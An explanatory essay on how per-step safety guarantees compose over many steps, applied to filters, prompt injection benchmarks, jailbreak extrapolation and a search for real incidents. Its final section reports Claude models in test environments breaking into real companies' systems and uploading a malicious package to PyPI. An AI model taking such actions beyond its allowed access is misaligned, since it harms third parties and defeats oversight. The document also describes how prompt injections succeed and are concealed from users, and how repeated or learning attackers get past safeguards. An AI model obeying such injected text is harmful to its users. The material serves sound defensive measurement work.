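# Per-step and cumulative safety guarantees against adaptive adversaries

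## What a guarantee for one step says about the whole run

A per-step guarantee bounds the harm, or the probability of failure, from a single query, action, attempt or round of a system. A cumulative guarantee bounds the total harm over a whole run or deployment, or the probability of any failure during it. Tests and proofs mostly give per-step guarantees, because testers can repeat and measure a single step, but the people the system affects care about the total. Deriving a cumulative guarantee from per-step guarantees is called composition. It is needed wherever a safeguard acts many times, such as in the release of statistics about private data, in algorithms that learn while they act, and in the filters and monitors around AI systems. The resulting guarantee depends on the horizon N, which is the number of steps over which harm counts, and on whether an adversary can learn from one step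 how to do better at the next.

### A filter that fails once in a thousand

Suppose a filter gives the wrong verdict on one input in 1,000 and always gives the same verdict on the same input. A user who sends 10,000 random inputs can expect about ten failures. An attacker who tries random inputs until the filter gets one wrong, then repeats that input for the rest of the 10,000, can expect about 9,000 failures, because the filter fails on every repeat.

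The 0.1% figure is an average-case guarantee. It holds on average over a fixed distribution of inputs and can fail on inputs that an adversary selects. The defender needs a history-conditional guarantee against the attacker, which is a per-step bound that holds whatever happened before. Both kinds of guarantee can have the same number, so readers cannot tell from the number alone which kind a tester has established.

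Bloom filters are a similar example from ordinary software. A Bloom filter is a compact record of a set that is used to check whether an item belongs to it. It occasionally gives a false "yes", with a probability ε that the designer chooses. *Bloom Filters, Adaptivity, and the Dictionary Problem* (Bender, Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2017) points out that ε holds for a single query only, and that an adversary can drive the error rate towards 1 by repeating queries that produced errors. Forbidding repeats does not solve the problem. *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (Naor and Yogev, 2014) describes a web proxy whose filter triggers a useless disk lookup on perhaps one request in a thousand. The proxy stores each page after such a lookup, so the same request cannot trigger another. But an attacker who times the responses can learn enough about the filter's internal random choices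 to find new requests that trigger lookups, and can end up forcing a slow lookup with almost every request.

Bender and colleagues require a stronger guarantee, an error probability of at most ε on every query for an absent item, "regardless of answers to previous queries". With that property, n such queries produce on the order of εn errors with high probability, even when an adversary picks them. A filter has to be designed to have this property. Theirs repairs itself after each error by fetching details of the stored item that caused the confusion and lengthening that item's fingerprint until the query no longer matches. They also prove that a filter cannot do this using only a small memory of its own, even if it is told about every error, so it has to get the extra details from outside.

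The attackers in these examples are adaptive adversaries because each chooses its next move after seeing what happened in earlier steps. An oblivious adversary fixes its moves in advance. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define the distinction precisely for a learner that suffers a loss in each round. The loss in round t depends only on the learner's action in that round if the adversary is oblivious, but may depend on all of the learner's actions so far if the adversary is adaptive. Adversaries with bounded memory fall between the two and react only to the last m moves.

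### The bound that composes

A history-conditional guarantee turns into a cumulative one in a few lines. Suppose that at every step, given any history without an earlier failure, the probability of failure is at most ε. Let p_t be the probability that step t fails given that no earlier step did. Many different histories can lead to step t without a failure. The bound holds for each of them, therefore also for their average, so p_t ≤ ε. The chain rule of probability gives the chance of a clean run as a product:

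P(no failure in N steps) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − p_N) ≥ (1 − ε)^N

and therefore

P(any failure in N steps) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^N ≤ Nε.

The last inequality holds because each step lowers the probability that the run is still clean by at most ε. The union bound (Boole's inequality) also gives the simpler bound Nε, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities.

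The steps need not be independent, because the factors above are conditional probabilities and the chain rule holds for any events. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use the same fact. They define an agent's payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, prove a bound for chains of reasoning steps in which the error rate may vary with everything that came before. If the error rate is at most ε at every state the process reaches, a chain of at most L steps fails with probability at most Lε.

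The bound also holds against an adaptive adversary. The history includes everything the adversary has learned and the result of any coin it has tossed. Given that history, the adversary's next move is fixed, and the premise already covers that move. It can make some histories more likely than others, but the same ε applies to all of them.

The only difficulty is satisfying the premise, and the filter with fixed verdicts does not satisfy it. Once an attacker knows an input on which the filter fails, the probability of failure at the next step is 1. This holds whether the attacker found the input on the defender's system or on their own copy before the run began.

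The premise covers only histories without an earlier failure. That is enough to bound the chance of *any* failure, but bounding the *number* of failures requires ε to hold after a failure as well. The attacker who searches at random and then repeats a success behaves exactly like the random user until the first success. Both therefore have the same chance, 1 − 0.999^N, of at least one failure in N tries, but over 10,000 tries the attacker causes about 900 times as many failures.

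With ε = 0.001 the two bounds on the chance of any failure come out as follows.

| Horizon N | 1 − (1 − ε)^N | Nε |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | above 100%, so no information |

A safeguard that fails once in a thousand steps can thus leave a 63% chance of failure over a thousand steps. To keep that chance at 1%, the defender would need an ε of about one in 100,000. The simple sum is useful only while N is much smaller than 1/ε. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) derives the same limit for conversations with a language model. Engineers still use the sum because it requires few assumptions. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a method for controlling vehicles in changing conditions, bounds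 the risk over each short block of steps and adds these bounds together, so the bound on total risk grows linearly with driving time.

The 63% is an upper bound. Reading it as a forecast also requires a lower bound on the risk of each step. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding result for AI agents that work through many iterations unattended. If the chance of compromise is *at least* ε at every iteration, whatever came before, the chance of compromise within N iterations is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^N. By that formula, a defence that stops 95% of attacks on one task is more likely than not to have failed after fourteen. The paper also warns that a deterministic guardrail that has blocked a message once will block it on every retry, so a constant ε overstates the risk from an attacker who retries without varying the attempt.

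### One average, many totals

Test results usually give the probability ε that a step fails, averaged over many runs. The expected number of failures in a run of N steps is then Nε, regardless of how failures at different steps are related, because expectations add. The chance that a run contains at least one failure does depend on how they are related, and can lie anywhere between ε and the smaller of Nε and 1.

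With ε still at 0.001 and N at 1,000, the chance of at least one failure depends on how the failures are correlated. At one extreme they are fully correlated, as when one system in a thousand has a hidden defect that makes it fail at every step. The chance of any failure is then only 0.1%, but a defective system fails 1,000 times. Bender and colleagues observe that an oblivious adversary can produce this pattern against a Bloom filter by picking one query in advance and repeating it. At the other extreme the failures are mutually exclusive. For example, an agent opens 1,000 files once each, in random order, and one of them carries an attack. Each step has a 0.1% chance of opening that file, and the run is certain to open it. Independent failures fall in between, with a 63% chance of at least one.

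The file example also shows how an average differs from a history-conditional bound. After 500 clean files, the chance that the next one is bad has doubled to one in 500, and after 999 it is certain. The union bound still holds because it needs only the unconditional probability of each event, but the tighter formula does not. Neither helps if the 0.1% comes from a test on random inputs and an attacker chooses the inputs in the real run, because the probabilities are then different.

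Whether correlation between failures helps or hurts depends on the harm. If a single failure ruins everything, fully correlated failures are the best case. If losses are small and add up, the expected loss is the same in all three cases, but correlation concentrates it in a few very bad runs. The essay *low stakes alignment* argues that when the payoff from any individual action is always small, developers can focus on an AI system's average performance over the decisions that come up, and correct bad behaviour by further training. This is a demanding condition, which fails if, for example, an AI system could quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources before anyone corrects it.

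### How the total grows

Over long horizons, the rate at which expected harm grows matters more than the starting figure. The table compares three ways it can grow, with the constants set so that each total is at most 1 after 1,000 steps.

| Growth of total harm | After 1,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in N (0.001 × N) | 1 | 1,000 | stays at 0.001 |
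| Slower than N (0.01 × N^(2/3)) | 1 | 100 | falls from 0.001 to 0.0001 |
| Constant (never above 1) | at most 1 | at most 1 | falls at least as fast as 1/N |

A fixed ε per step gives a total that grows linearly with the number of steps, N. Learning theory usually aims for slower than linear growth in regret, which is how much worse a learner does over a run than the best alternative in some comparison class. The average regret per step then goes to zero, though the total may still rise without limit. Plaut and colleagues object that this standard implicitly assumes that no mistake is fatal, since it allows any number of mistakes as long as they become rarer.

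A constant bound on the total is the strongest of these results. One way to get it is to halt the agent once it has used up a fixed budget of suspect actions, as in the system that Wu, Jia and colleagues propose. Under their assumptions, the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions has an upper bound that does not depend on N.

A defender can also keep going and tighten the standard at every step. Allow step t a failure probability of

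ε_t = 6ε / (π²t²).

Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6, these allowances sum to ε over infinitely many steps, so by the union bound the probability of any failure is at most ε over every horizon. With ε = 0.05, the allowed failure probability falls from 3% at the first step to 0.03% at the tenth and 0.0003% at the hundredth. The first step uses 61% of the total allowance.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies schedules of this kind to a system that improves itself by adopting changes to its own model or training. A failure here means adopting a change that brings no improvement. Each candidate change must pass a statistical test on fresh data, and the test at attempt k may pass a useless change with probability at most ε_k. The chance of ever adopting a useless change then stays below ε, provided each test is valid given the history that produced its candidate.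 One version of the test uses a supermartingale, a running score that cannot rise on average if the change is useless, which lets the tester check the score several times during the test.

Such a schedule also makes good changes more likely to fail the test. Most of the experiments use the similar schedule ε/[k(k + 1)], which also sums to ε. In one synthetic setting, a modest real improvement had a 28.7% chance of passing at a constant error level of 5%, but a 4.6% chance at the level the schedule allows for the tenth attempt, with the same cap on data. In 2,000 simulated runs of another task, the scheduled tests never let a useless change through, whereas a quick screening let at least one through in 76.5% of runs. The scheduled tests needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations as the screening. Testing every change at a constant 5% also produced no errors in that experiment, with somewhat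 less work. The schedule therefore added a proof covering runs of any length there, but no visible gain in safety.

The burden of a shrinking error allowance depends on whether the defender can collect more evidence. Wu, Yin and colleagues give a sample-size formula for a simple fixed-sample test. With ε at 5% and an 80% chance of recognising a given improvement, the thousandth attempt needs a little under three times as much data as the first, which is a manageable increase. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies a gate that can't reduce its errors by collecting more evidence and must judge each change by a score on which safe and unsafe changes overlap. Lowering the rate at which this gate accepts unsafe changes also lowers the rate at which it accepts safe ones. If the allowance shrinks like 1/tᵖ for any p above 1,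 such as 1/t², the expected number of safe changes the gate ever accepts is finite, just like the expected number of unsafe ones.

The fixed total causes the problem more than the shape of the schedule does. Scrivens allows the gate one expected unsafe acceptance over a million steps, spread evenly. When the average scores of safe and unsafe changes are one standard deviation apart, the best possible gate accepts about 87 of a million safe changes, while a verifier that accepts only what it can prove safe accepts about 500,000. A safeguard that cannot gather more evidence per step can therefore stay within a fixed lifetime total mainly by refusing nearly every change.

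### Harm that no single step contains

All these bounds assume that the total harm is the sum, or the union, of harms visible at single steps. That assumption often fails. If an attacker splits a harmful task into requests that are each harmless, no step contains a failure, so every p_t and the bound on their sum can be zero even though the attacker completes the task.

A history-conditional guarantee does not solve this problem by itself, because conditioning on the past changes the probability of a failure but not its definition. If "failure" means a request that is dangerous taken alone, a safeguard can meet its bound after every possible history and still miss harm that arises from several requests together. The chain rule becomes useful again if the defender redefines failure at step t as a step that completes something harmful in combination with earlier steps. To enforce that definition,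 the safeguard needs a record of those steps.

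## Prompt injection tests scored per attempt and over many attempts

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent reads while it works, such as web pages, emails, files or the output of other programs. An agent that obeys the instruction as if it came from the user may leak private data, delete files or send money, and a single step can do all the harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the example of a user asking an agent to summarise an email whose hidden text tells the agent to send out recent internal communications. Since one success may be enough, an attacker who can try repeatedly cares about the chance of succeeding at least once.

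A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model, describing the model's abilities and safety tests. Some cards report an attack success rate at k, which is the share of targets that an attacker breaches at least once within k attempts. Each target is a test scenario with a task for the agent, a place where the attacker can put text, and a harmful action that the attacker wants the agent to take. At k = 1, the rate is the average success rate of a single attempt. At larger k, it is a cumulative rate over a short series of attempts.

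Testers can work out the rate at k from a stock of recorded attempts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, use an exact formula. If s of M recorded attempts on a target succeeded, the chance that a random selection of k of them contains a success is

1 − C(M − s, k) / C(M, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With two successes in 100 recorded attempts, the chance is 2% for k = 1 and 19% for k = 10. Averaging over the targets gives the rate at k.

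### Two benchmarks

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 uses the Agent Red Teaming benchmark (ART). The security company Gray Swan built ART from attacks that expert red teamers had submitted to an online arena, selecting those that had worked on several models. It measured success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. For Opus 4.5, the attack success rates were 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The card has one chart for instructions hidden in external data and another that also includes direct manipulation of the model by its user. The Decoder does not specify which chart the figures come from, so they may include direct manipulation.

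Anthropic has since retired ART because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the benchmark no longer distinguished between them. The card for Opus 5 instead uses the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, again selected because they worked on many models. Against Opus 5, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with up to 15. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%, so one attempt against Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 against Opus 5. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public interfaces, which may include safeguards.

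The two benchmarks use different scenarios and attacks, so the drop from 4.7% for Opus 4.5 to 0.2% for Opus 5 does not measure progress. Progress can be measured within IPI, where the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, the direct predecessor of Opus 5.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation in the card. It also describes an exception in which the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the exception as text that users paste in themselves. A per-attempt rate covers only the attack routes that testers tried, so a new model can improve on all of them and still get worse on another.

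The next table compares the measured rates with the predictions of the previous section's formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the rate for a single attempt.

| Benchmark | Model | Single attempt | k | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| ART | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| IPI | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
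| IPI | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| IPI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

The formula's estimate is too high in every row. Rounding matters for Opus 5, because the reported 0.2% could be a true rate as low as 0.15%, but even that rate gives an estimate of 2.2%, which is still too high. For Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts, the formula predicts that fewer than 1% of targets would resist every attempt, but 37% did in the test.

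### Why the formula is too high

The formula treats every target as equally hard. Suppose each attempt on target i succeeds with probability θᵢ, independently of other attempts on that target. The chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is then 1 − (1 − θᵢ)^N, and the attack success rate at N is the average of this chance over all targets. As θ rises, the chance rises steeply at first and then flattens, because making a target easier adds little once an attack is almost certain to succeed. By Jensen's inequality, the attack success rate at N is therefore lower than 1 − (1 − θ)^N evaluated at the average θ, unless all targets are equally hard.

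The other extreme is full correlation, as in the previous section, where every attempt succeeds against some targets and none succeeds against the rest. An average success rate of 4.7% per attempt is therefore compatible with any rate from 4.7% to 99% over 100 attempts, and only further attempts on the same targets can narrow the range.

Anthropic's tests with automated attackers show how much vulnerability can vary between targets. For coding and computer use, Anthropic used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that searches for attacks and improves them. For browser use, it used its own set of attacks by professional red teamers. The table gives the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking and no extra safeguards.

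| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Success per attempt | Formula | Scenarios breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 67% | 13 of 40 (33%) |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 66% | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 31% | 11 of 129 (9%) |

Attacks succeed at almost the same rate per attempt in coding and computer use, but the share of scenarios breached is more than four times as high in coding. In computer use, all of the roughly 15 successes among 2,800 attempts were in one scenario, and all 200 attempts failed in each of the other 13. In the browser test, only 0.93% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded, a quarter of the rate for Opus 5, yet attackers breached nine scenarios with Sonnet 5, almost as many as the 11 with Opus 5.

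Repeated attacks could also produce this pattern, as could unequal difficulty. Once an attack works on a scenario, repeating it adds successes without adding breached scenarios, as with the attacker in the previous section who repeats one bad input to a filter. Both effects raise the success rate per attempt relative to the number of scenarios breached, and the published totals do not separate them.

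A safeguard can also lower the success rate of single attempts without lowering the rate over many attempts. In the Opus 4.5 card, safeguards for computer use cut the single-attempt rate against the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking from 14.2% to 9.1%, but the rate within 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. With so few scenarios, that rise may be chance, but a defender who looked only at single attempts would have expected a clear improvement. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that safeguards lowered the rate at 200 attempts on computer use from 78.6% to 57.1%. The same model withstood all the attacks in a coding environment.

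### Extrapolating from a few attempts

Testing every target hundreds or thousands of times is expensive, so a tester would like to predict the attack success rate over a large number of attempts, N, from a small number. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for jailbreaks, which are a user's attempts to get a model to answer harmful requests it should refuse. In best-of-N sampling, the attacker makes N attempts, usually with random variations, and needs only one to work.

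Their model assumes that the success probabilities θ of the targets follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its density is proportional to θ^(α−1)(1 − θ)^(β−1), and the constant that makes the total probability 1 is 1/B(α, β), where B is the Beta function. A target with success probability θ withstands N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Multiplying the density by this factor only changes the exponent β − 1 to β + N − 1, so the average over all targets is a ratio of two Beta functions:

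ASR(N) = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β).

At N = 1 this reduces to α/(α + β), the mean of the distribution. For large N, the share of targets not yet compromised shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). A small α means that many targets are very hard to compromise, so further attempts add successes slowly.

For Opus 4.5, the published success rates of 4.7% for a single attempt and 63% at 100 attempts are enough to fix both parameters, giving α ≈ 0.37 and β ≈ 7.4. Under this model, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after i failures on the same target is α/(α + β + i). It starts at 4.7% and falls to 2.1% after ten failures and 0.3% after a hundred. It falls because the easy targets have already been broken and those that remain are mostly hard, not because the defence has become stronger.

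The third published figure, a measured rate of 33.6% at ten attempts, can be used to check the fitted Beta model. The model gives 27.5%, which is slightly further off than the plain formula's 38%. At 100 attempts, however, the plain formula misses the rate by 36 points.

A cruder model fits better here. It assumes that each attempt succeeds with a probability of about 7.5% against 63% of the targets and never succeeds against the other 37%. This also matches the rates at 1 and 100 attempts, and gives 34% at ten. No Beta distribution has this shape, because one with two peaks has them at 0 and 1, not at 0 and 7.5%. At 1,000 attempts, the Beta model gives about 84%, while the two-group model still gives 63%. The three published rates are not enough to show which model is more accurate, because after a hundred attempts a target that can never be breached looks much the same as one that is breached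 once in a thousand attempts.

Feng and colleagues had much more data to fit. They recorded the outcome of each attempt on 159 harmful requests from a standard set, and chose the α and β that made the recorded counts most likely. They then started from the measured success rate at n attempts and used the model only for the growth beyond it:

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α.

They tried three attack methods on two models, with two automated judges of success, for a total of 12 combinations. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The comparison method applied the independent-attempts formula to each request's observed success rate. Its average error was 12.04 points, and its errors were always underestimates. If a request withstands all 100 test attempts, that method estimates its success probability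 as zero and predicts that no number of further attempts will succeed, whereas the Beta model allows for a success probability too small to show up in 100 attempts.

The Beta method's largest error was also an underestimate, of about six points. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted parameters can change with the set of requests, the attack, the model or the judge. They also found that the ranking of attacks depends on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method was less successful than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A developer who ranks threats by their single-attempt success rates may therefore prepare for the wrong threat.

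### What repeated sampling needs

Extra attempts help only if something varies between them. Zhang and colleagues discovered that one arm of their experiment used a fixed attack text and always took the model's most likely answer, so its hundred attempts were effectively one attempt repeated. They reran the experiment with random variation in the model's answers.

The variation can also come from the defence. Zhang and colleagues tested one that asks the model to judge a request and answer it in the same response, so each attempt gets a new safety verdict. On one model, this defence stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, but 12 of 100 harmful requests still got at least one harmful answer within 100 attempts. A separate classifier that screened requests stopped only 95.6% of attempts, but only ten of the 100 requests got a harmful answer. The independent-attempts formula would give about 18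 requests for the first defence and 99 for the second. The classifier's failures must have been heavily concentrated, since 4.4% of all attempts spread over ten requests is an average success rate of about 44% on each. Zhang and colleagues recommend screening with a separate call that always gives the same verdict on the same input. They measured only how this affects attacks, not how much delay it adds or how many requests it wrongly refuses.

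An attacker may succeed just by repeating a plain request. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model. None succeeded in their main test. When they asked for 100 answers to each request at an ordinary setting for randomness, an AI judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

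The figure was 100% under a cruder judge, which counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, including some that were incoherent or off topic. A judge's errors accumulate over attempts just as successes do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, an attacker who never succeeds will appear to have breached 63% of targets after 100 attempts. A judge accurate enough for single attempts may therefore be useless for measuring success at large k.

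### A public competition

The most detailed public record of people attacking agents comes from a three-week competition that Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes. Excluding duplicates, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*).

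The 41 scenarios involved agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In each, the participant controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a code comment, and tried to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In most scenarios a program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and an AI judge checked whether its final reply to the user concealed what had happened. An attempt usually had to pass both checks. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and could revise the attempt as often as they liked. The organisers hid the names of the models.

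Every model was vulnerable to some attacks, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. These rates would be higher if attacks did not have to be concealed to count as successes. The most robust models, including Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, carried out the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts, but in more than half of those cases the reply failed the judge's criteria. Unconcealed attacks still matter, because a user whose money is already gone is not much better off for knowing about the attack.

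Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models to see which ones transferred. Attacks that had broken robust models often worked on others too. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks rarely transferred from weaker models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, to robust ones. Of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One family of almost identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

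The single-attempt attack success rate against Opus 4.5 is 0.5% over everything the participants tried, 2.5% over the successful attacks in the rerun, and 4.7% over the selected attacks in ART. Much of the difference comes from who chose the attacks, though the scenarios and the definition of success also differ between these tests. Each figure is an average-case guarantee for attacks drawn at random from its own pool, but an attacker who knows which attacks work will not choose at random.

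Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability in a single turn because participants saw the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while real attackers usually have less information. But a skilled attacker can have a much higher success rate, because the reported rates are averages that include beginners and failed experiments. A small number of participants made a disproportionate share of the attempts, and four individuals each produced one of the four attack families that worked across the most scenarios.

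### Attackers who learn between attempts

In best-of-N sampling, the attacker does not use the results of earlier attempts, except to stop after a success. The chance of success on a given target is the same each time, and a long run of failures is evidence that the target is hard. An attacker who learns can also use failures to choose what to try next, so the chance of success can rise with each attempt. The plain formula is then no longer an upper bound on the risk, and the Beta model can underestimate the risk too.

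Suppose a random attempt succeeds once in a thousand times, but the agent's response to each failure lets the attacker rule out half of the remaining possibilities. About ten attempts are then enough, since 2^10 is 1,024, but the formula for independent attempts gives only a 1% chance of success within ten attempts.

IPI and ART replay attacks from a fixed collection, so their rates at k attempts measure an attacker who samples from that collection. Anthropic warns in both cards that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and adds tests with attackers who refine their methods. These attackers do not always learn from the model under test. For Opus 5's coding results, Anthropic let the attacker train on earlier models in the same scenarios and then used it against Opus 5. For computer use, the attacker could optimise directly against the test cases.

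In the competition, where participants did learn, the number of successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Several models had a steeper stretch between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, which Dziemian and colleagues suggest may reflect participants discovering effective strategies and reusing them. Because these totals combine a changing group of participants across dozens of scenarios, the steady rate may not hold for one person working on one target.

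The transfer results show that an attacker can do much of this learning on a different model. An attack that works on a robust model succeeds on the first attempt against a weaker one about half the time or more. The weaker model's developer would record a single attempt, although the attacker may have made hundreds to develop the attack. Practising on weak models seems to help little against the strongest ones, at least for the attacks in this competition.

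With its strongest safeguards on, Opus 5 withstood every attack in all 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder reported this in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but also cited OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. If attackers could breach 2.3% of such scenarios within ten attempts, a sample of 129 would still show no breach about 5% of the time. The result is therefore strong evidence that these attacks rarely work in scenarios of this kind, but weaker evidence about attackers who make more than ten attempts or have studied the safeguards.

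### What rate limits and bans change

Anthropic notes that its adaptive tests favour the attacker, because real attackers usually do not know the details of the target system and are more likely to be detected the more attempts they make. The attack success rate at 200 attempts is relevant only if an attacker can make that many.

A rate limit by itself only slows the attacker down. At ten attempts a day, 100 attempts take ten days, but the chance that at least one of them succeeds is the same as without the limit. The delay helps if the defender uses it to notice the attack and fix the weakness.

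A ban shortens the horizon. Suppose each attempt on a target succeeds with probability θ, and each failure leads to a ban with probability d. The attacker's chance of succeeding before the ban is

θ / [1 − (1 − θ)(1 − d)].

With θ = 0.2% and d = 10%, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is 2.0%, however many attempts they make. If the defender catches only 1% of failures, the chance rises to 17%. An attacker who can open new accounts starts over with each one, and ten accounts raise the chance to 18% even when the defender catches 10% of failures. Sending many attempts at once also weakens a ban, because many can go through before the defender reacts to the first.

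Account-level measures work better against jailbreaks than against hidden instructions. A user who tries to jailbreak a model has an account that the provider can monitor and close. Someone who plants text on a public web page needs no account with the provider, and every agent that reads the page makes another attempt for the attacker from an innocent user's account. Anthropic points out that one such text can compromise any agent that processes it, without the attacker choosing a victim. If 10,000 agents read a page and the text works on 0.2% of them, the attacker can expect 20 successes without trying any target twice. Per-account limits would not detect anything unusual, so the provider would have to recognise the text, or the page it came from, across many users' sessions.

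## Rare failures counted over hundreds of millions of transcripts

A few thousand attempts are enough to measure an attack success rate if attacks succeed fairly often, but they would probably include no examples of much rarer failures. To find those, a developer has to search the records of what its models have already done. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports the first round of such a search. It began after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic wanted to know whether its Claude models had also reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed.

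### Three incidents, then four

On July 23, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a practice machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

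Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model broke into a company's application after losing contact with its practice target, and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The list of 141,006 runs was incomplete. Anthropic reported in September that it had relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, which are the logs of what a model read, reasoned and did. The agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. The missing runs included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible,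 tried and failed to abort it, and then broke into a third party's machine.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included transcripts from training environments, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts for parts of a task. A scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

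### Choosing the denominator

The failure rate from the search depends on whether one counts incidents or runs. The Opus 4.7 incident consisted of four runs against the same company, so the three incidents counted in July were six runs, and the four counted in September were seven.

| Failures | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents | 141,006 evaluation runs | 2.1 per 100,000 |
| 6 runs | 141,006 evaluation runs | 4.3 per 100,000 |
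| 4 incidents | 481 million transcripts | 8.3 per billion |
| 7 runs | 481 million transcripts | 14.6 per billion |

The incident rate in the first row is about 2,600 times the rate in the third. Both are correct, but they measure different things. Eight in a billion is the rate for Anthropic's whole recorded workload. If the company produced another 481 million transcripts with the same mix of tasks, models and precautions, it could expect about four more incidents. We can learn very little from this rate about the risk in cybersecurity exercises, because they make up a small part of the mix, and adding 481 million harmless coding tasks would halve the rate without making any exercise safer.

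Two in 100,000 is the better figure for someone planning more exercises like July's. At that rate, 10,000 further runs under the old conditions would lead to about 0.2 incidents. This rate excludes the fourth incident because it came from outside the set of 141,006. Dividing all four incidents by the 9.2 million flagged transcripts measures the filter's performance, not the failure rate. By that measure, Claude had to review 2.3 million transcripts for each incident.

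Neither rate shows how a model behaves once it is in the situation that led to the incidents, with an exercise it cannot solve as intended and an open route to the internet. The overall rate is a product:

P(incident) = P(situation arises) × P(harmful action, given the situation).

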